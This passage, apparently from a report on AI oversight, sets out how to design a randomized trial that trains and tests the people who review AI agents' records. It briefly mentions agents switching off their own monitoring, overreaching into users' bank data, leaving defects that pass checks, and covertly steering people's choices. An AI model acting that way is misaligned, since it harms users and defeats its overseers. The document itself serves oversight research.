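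Some industries require people to keep practicing. US rules cited by Gan and Gan bar airline pilots from flying a type of aircraft unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in it in the past 90 days. Reactor operators who don't work a minimum number of shifts each quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume, and all operators take an operating test every year. Some evidence supports the emphasis on recent practice. Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach.

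Requiring a minimum number of shifts without the tool would help an overseer of rare risks less than requiring a minimum number of landings helps a pilot. Every flight ends in a landing, but an overseer can work for months without the tool and never see a bad case. The required practice would have to include seeded bad cases, reviewed with the tool off.

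## Designing a trial with overseers

An organization that pays for practice sessions needs to know whether they work and how long the benefit lasts. One example is a team that reads records of AI agents' work to find rare harmful actions, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring. In a trial, the team would first measure its errors and choose an intervention. It would then randomly assign reviewers to the intervention, test them over three months and maintain whatever gain remains.

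No AI company appears to have published such a trial. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. Apollo has planted failures in agents' records to find out what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors miss. The researchers write that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

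### People who check AI agents' work

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) found existing research on the oversight of agents largely conceptual, so they interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested professional AI evaluators or red-team reviewers. The closest experiments tested programmers, office workers and members of the public.

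In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervised a coding agent on six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. In the first round, people fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%). After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 (51%) in the second round.

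Either feedback or practice could explain this large improvement, because everyone got the feedback. The extra vigilance may also fade quickly. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from just six people. If the pattern is real, the vigilance is unlikely to last for someone who reads thousands of harmless records between bad ones.

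People also usually didn't realize when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a technology company judge whether a web-browsing agent's answers were right. The employees used either the usual record of the agent's steps or a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 73% with the usual record and 77% with the new display, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published figures imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers. The new display also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8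 out of 7, up from 3.6).

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. People who reviewed every action themselves blocked 60% of these overreaching actions. When a model approved routine actions and passed the rest to people, including all 7 overreaching ones, people blocked 54%. Those who wrote standing rules in advance blocked 40%, mostly because they had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when asked. Yan assigned the late recruits to this last group without randomizing, so it is not fully comparable with the others.

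Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted this as overreach, but a traveler might welcome it. A trial needs test cases with clearer answers, so at least two experts should agree on the answer to each case before anyone else sees it.

Bad cases were common in all three experiments, and none of them tested people after a delay.

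### Measuring the team's errors

The team first adds seeded cases to its work for a few weeks, with any AI tool turned off, and calculates each reviewer's d' and criterion. It also decides how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one miss.

The seeded cases should test reviewers on the task they actually do. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote also said they often approved some type of agent action without close review. Good results on code would therefore be weak evidence that the same people approve actions carefully.

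Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. This shows how much the whole system could gain from training the reviewers. Suppose the monitors flag 70% of planted flaws and people read everything flagged. Raising the share of flagged flaws that reviewers catch from 60% to 75% would then raise the share caught overall from 42% to about 53%. If people read only 50 of every 100,000 flagged transcripts, improving how the system picks those 50 could easily matter more than training them to review better.

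Suppose the team finds that its reviewers often fail to notice harmful actions, so they need practice rather than a lower cutoff. The team chooses an AI tutor that questions the reviewer's verdict on each practice record, then reveals and explains the answer. Some of the records are safe, so reviewers also learn about their false alarms.

### Four arms

| Arm | During the training month | Afterward |
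|---|---|---|
| No tool | Ordinary work | Ordinary work |
| Aid | Ordinary work, with an AI system's advice on every record | The same, except in tests without the tool |
| AI training | Four hours a week of practice records with the AI tutor | Ordinary work |
| Practice without AI | The same records and hours, with a written answer after each verdict | Ordinary work |

Comparing AI training with no tool shows whether the training works at all. Comparing it with practice without AI, using old cases and an answer sheet, shows whether the AI contributes anything further. In the aid arm, results with the tool on show what it adds, and results with the tool off show whether relying on it has reduced the reviewers' skill.

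All four arms have to run at the same time, because judgment can change without any intervention. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 57 researchers to rate the same item twice, and their ratings drifted by 0.61 points out of 10. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which tested nine kinds of AI assistance on people who check AI output for factual errors, repeated its unassisted condition alongside the assisted ones because raters' performance may vary with the time of day or the week.

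A computer should assign reviewers to arms at random, after grouping them by their first test score and experience. Skill made a large difference in the coding experiment, where beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. If reviewers on the same shift discuss their cases, assigning the whole shift to the same arm is safer, though this requires more people.

The team should write down the main outcome, the exclusions and the analysis before the trial starts. Chan, Boutron and Hopewell's *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* is the current guideline for randomized trial protocols. A sensible main outcome is the overseers' hit rate on new records without the tool, three months after training, with a limit on false alarms.

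### What to test, and when

| Time | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | All arms | None |
| Right after training | All arms | Aid arm |
| One month later | All arms | Aid arm |
| Three months later | All arms | All arms, after the test without the tool |

The other three arms don't see the tool until the very end, because earlier contact with it could affect their later results.

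Each test without the tool might contain 250 records that nobody on the team has seen: 225 safe ones, 20 with harmful actions of the kinds used in practice, and 5 with a kind of harmful action that the reviewer never practiced on. The kind held back should vary between reviewers, so that one unusually hard kind doesn't distort the result. At five minutes per record, a test takes about 21 hours, which can be spread over two or three weeks of ordinary work.

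People also need time to adjust after a change in conditions. Becker and colleagues gave their students 50 practice displays before each block, at the block's usual prevalence and without feedback, so they could settle on a threshold. Reviewers who have just lost their tool should also read some practice records that don't count toward the results.

The tests with the tool should include errors planted in its advice, to measure how much overseers defer to it. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes a useful example, an experiment in which 300 people reported illegal online content with one of two kinds of AI assistance. Each person received advice with one of three kinds of error (a near miss, too broad, or out of scope), as well as correct advice in one case. In a trial with agents' records, the planted errors could be passing a harmful action as safe, flagging a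 harmless one, or flagging the right record for the wrong reason.

A trial measures deference by how much more often people make an error when the tool suggests it. If reviewers pass 40% of harmful records when working alone and 60% of equally hard ones when the tool calls them safe, deference has added 20 percentage points to their error rate. The test should also include correct advice, since reviewers who reject everything the tool says would otherwise get a perfect score.

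Planted errors must be few, or people will rightly stop trusting the tool. If the tool is normally right on 95% of records, planting 10 errors in a test of 250 records lowers its accuracy to about 91%. Planted errors must also appear only on seeded records, because a false "safe" on a live record could let a real incident through.

Managers who approve decisions need a different version of this test. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies plant flawed proposals from AI agents and count how many the managers reject. They cite a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favor.

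### How many bad cases a trial needs

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of harmful actions and the team hopes training will raise this to 75%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size (80% power), and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of bad cases in each arm is then

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

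Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, 0.60 and 0.75, and p̄ is their average, 0.675. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. The two terms in the bracket are about 1.298 and 0.550, so n = 1.848²/0.0225, or about 152.

The trial has to seed known harmful records among the ordinary ones. If one record in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers in each arm would otherwise have to read about 152,000 records to see 152 harmful ones, which would take 58 years at 50 records a week. Someone would also have to check every record the reviewers passed to find out how many harmful ones they missed.

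The figure of 152 assumes that every verdict is independent, as if a different person had judged each case. In fact, a careful reviewer catches most of the bad cases and a careless one misses many, so 20 verdicts from one person tell the team less than one verdict from each of 20 people. The usual correction multiplies the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of bad cases per reviewer and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. The table shows how many reviewers each arm then needs.

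| Bad cases per reviewer | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 29 | 43 |
| 20 | 15 | 23 | 37 |
| 50 | 11 | 18 | 33 |

If each reviewer judges 20 bad cases and ρ is 0.1, the trial needs 23 reviewers per arm, or 92 in all. Increasing the number of bad cases to 50 would cut only 5 reviewers per arm and more than double each reviewer's reading. Adjusting for each reviewer's score before training is more efficient, and reduces the number of reviewers by about a third if scores before and after training correlate at 0.6.

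Results vary between cases as well as between people. In the coding experiment, people fixed between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. The trial should use many different harmful actions, rotate them among arms and test dates, and account for differences between cases in the analysis, as Yan did.

Showing that the AI itself helps is much harder. If practice without AI raises the hit rate to 70% and the AI tutor raises it to 75%, detecting the difference takes about 1,250 bad cases per arm, or roughly 180 reviewers per arm after the same correction for clustering. A single company could perhaps show that its training beats ordinary work, but several companies would probably have to pool their results to learn whether the AI is worth paying for, unless the AI's advantage is large.

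Detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8% takes about 1,060 safe records per arm, before adjusting for clustering by reviewer. The 23 reviewers would read 5,175 safe records in each test, but that is enough only if they differ very little in how readily they flag records.

The team should also record how long it takes to act on a flag, because extra false alarms lengthen the queue. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them at 50 a week would take almost two years.

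A team of six can't run this trial alone, but it can test an aid by having each reviewer work with it in some weeks and without it in others, in random order. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used a similar design, in which each person did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. It also showed everyone recordings of the agent, so they all judged the same behavior. Alternating weeks can't be used to test training, because reviewers who have been trained can't go back to being untrained.

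### How seeding distorts the result

Seeding makes harmful actions seem more common, so overseers in every arm will probably catch a larger share of them at 10% prevalence than they would at 0.1%. Comparing the arms is still fair because all overseers read the same mixture, but the hit rates are a poor guide to performance in ordinary work.

The comparison can also understate the benefit of training if the training works mainly by making reviewers expect more harmful actions. Untrained reviewers pick up the same expectation from the test, which shrinks the difference between the arms.

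Lower prevalence would make the test more realistic but much longer. At 10% prevalence, a reviewer must read 200 records to see 20 harmful ones, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. At 1%, the reviewer must read 2,000 records, which takes 167 hours, or about a month of full-time reading. A compromise is to run the main tests at 10% and have a few reviewers from each arm do the last test at 1% or 2%, to see how far their hit rates fall.

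Reviewers may also recognize real records with inserted harmful actions by small flaws, such as an odd timestamp. Trial designers should therefore make harmless edits to a similar number of safe records, so that signs of editing don't reveal which records are harmful. After the last test, reviewers can mark the records they think someone altered for the trial. If they mark the harmful records they caught no more often than the edited safe records, recognition probably did not inflate their scores.

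Even suspecting a test may change how people behave, so Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate detection. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which filming people improved their overall detection but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. All four arms should therefore be observed in the same way and know the same amount about the seeding. Someone outside the team should keep the list of seeded records and intercept flags on them before anyone shuts down a real system.

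### People who leave the trial

Nearly a third of the participants in the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment quit because they were required to use a chatbot. Employees can't leave a trial as easily, but they can skip sessions, change jobs or ask to go back to ordinary work, and those who struggle with the training may be the most likely to do so.

Suppose 3 of the 23 reviewers in the AI training arm leave and the other 20 average 75%. Nobody leaves the no-tool arm, which averages 60%, so the measured gain is 15 points. If the 3 who left would have scored 50%, the training arm's true average is about 72% and the real gain is about 12 points. The team should invite everyone to the tests, including people who stopped training, and count them in the arm they started in. It should also recalculate the result with pessimistic scores for those who never return, and recruit a few more people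 than the table requires.

### Keeping the gain

Research supports some parts of a maintenance plan, while others rest on practice elsewhere or on judgment.

| Part of the plan | Support | What is judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A second training session within two weeks | Some evidence, from debiasing games | That it helps reviewers of agents' records |
| A refresher every three months | None at that interval | All of it |
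| Seeded cases in regular work, with feedback | Experiments show more hits while seeding continues | How many, and how often to replace them |
| One day a month without the tool | Rules for pilots and reactor operators, and some evidence that recent practice matters | The frequency |
| Retraining after a low score | Precedent in US airport screening | The cutoff |
| New practice cases whenever the agents or the tool change | None | All of it |

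The evidence on repeated sessions is mixed. Korteling and colleagues reviewed experiments in which people played a debiasing game once or twice. In the two experiments by Clegg and colleagues, the sessions were 7 to 12 days apart. Playing twice left people less prone to confirmation bias eight weeks later in one, and to projection bias 12 weeks later in the other. Other researchers found that a second session reduced the bias blind spot at first but made no difference after eight weeks. No experiment in the review tested a refresher months after the original training.

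The cutoff for retraining should allow for luck. Suppose the team tests each reviewer on 20 seeded bad cases and retrains anyone who catches 11 or fewer. A reviewer whose true hit rate has fallen to 50% has about a 75% chance of being retrained, and one whose true hit rate is still 75% has a 4% chance. With a test every quarter, about 15% of the reviewers with a 75% hit rate would be retrained at least once a year. With a monthly test, 39% would.

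Unnecessary retraining does little harm if the course is short and carries no stigma. If a low score threatens reviewers' jobs, they will protect themselves by flagging more records, so the trigger for retraining also needs an upper limit on false alarms.
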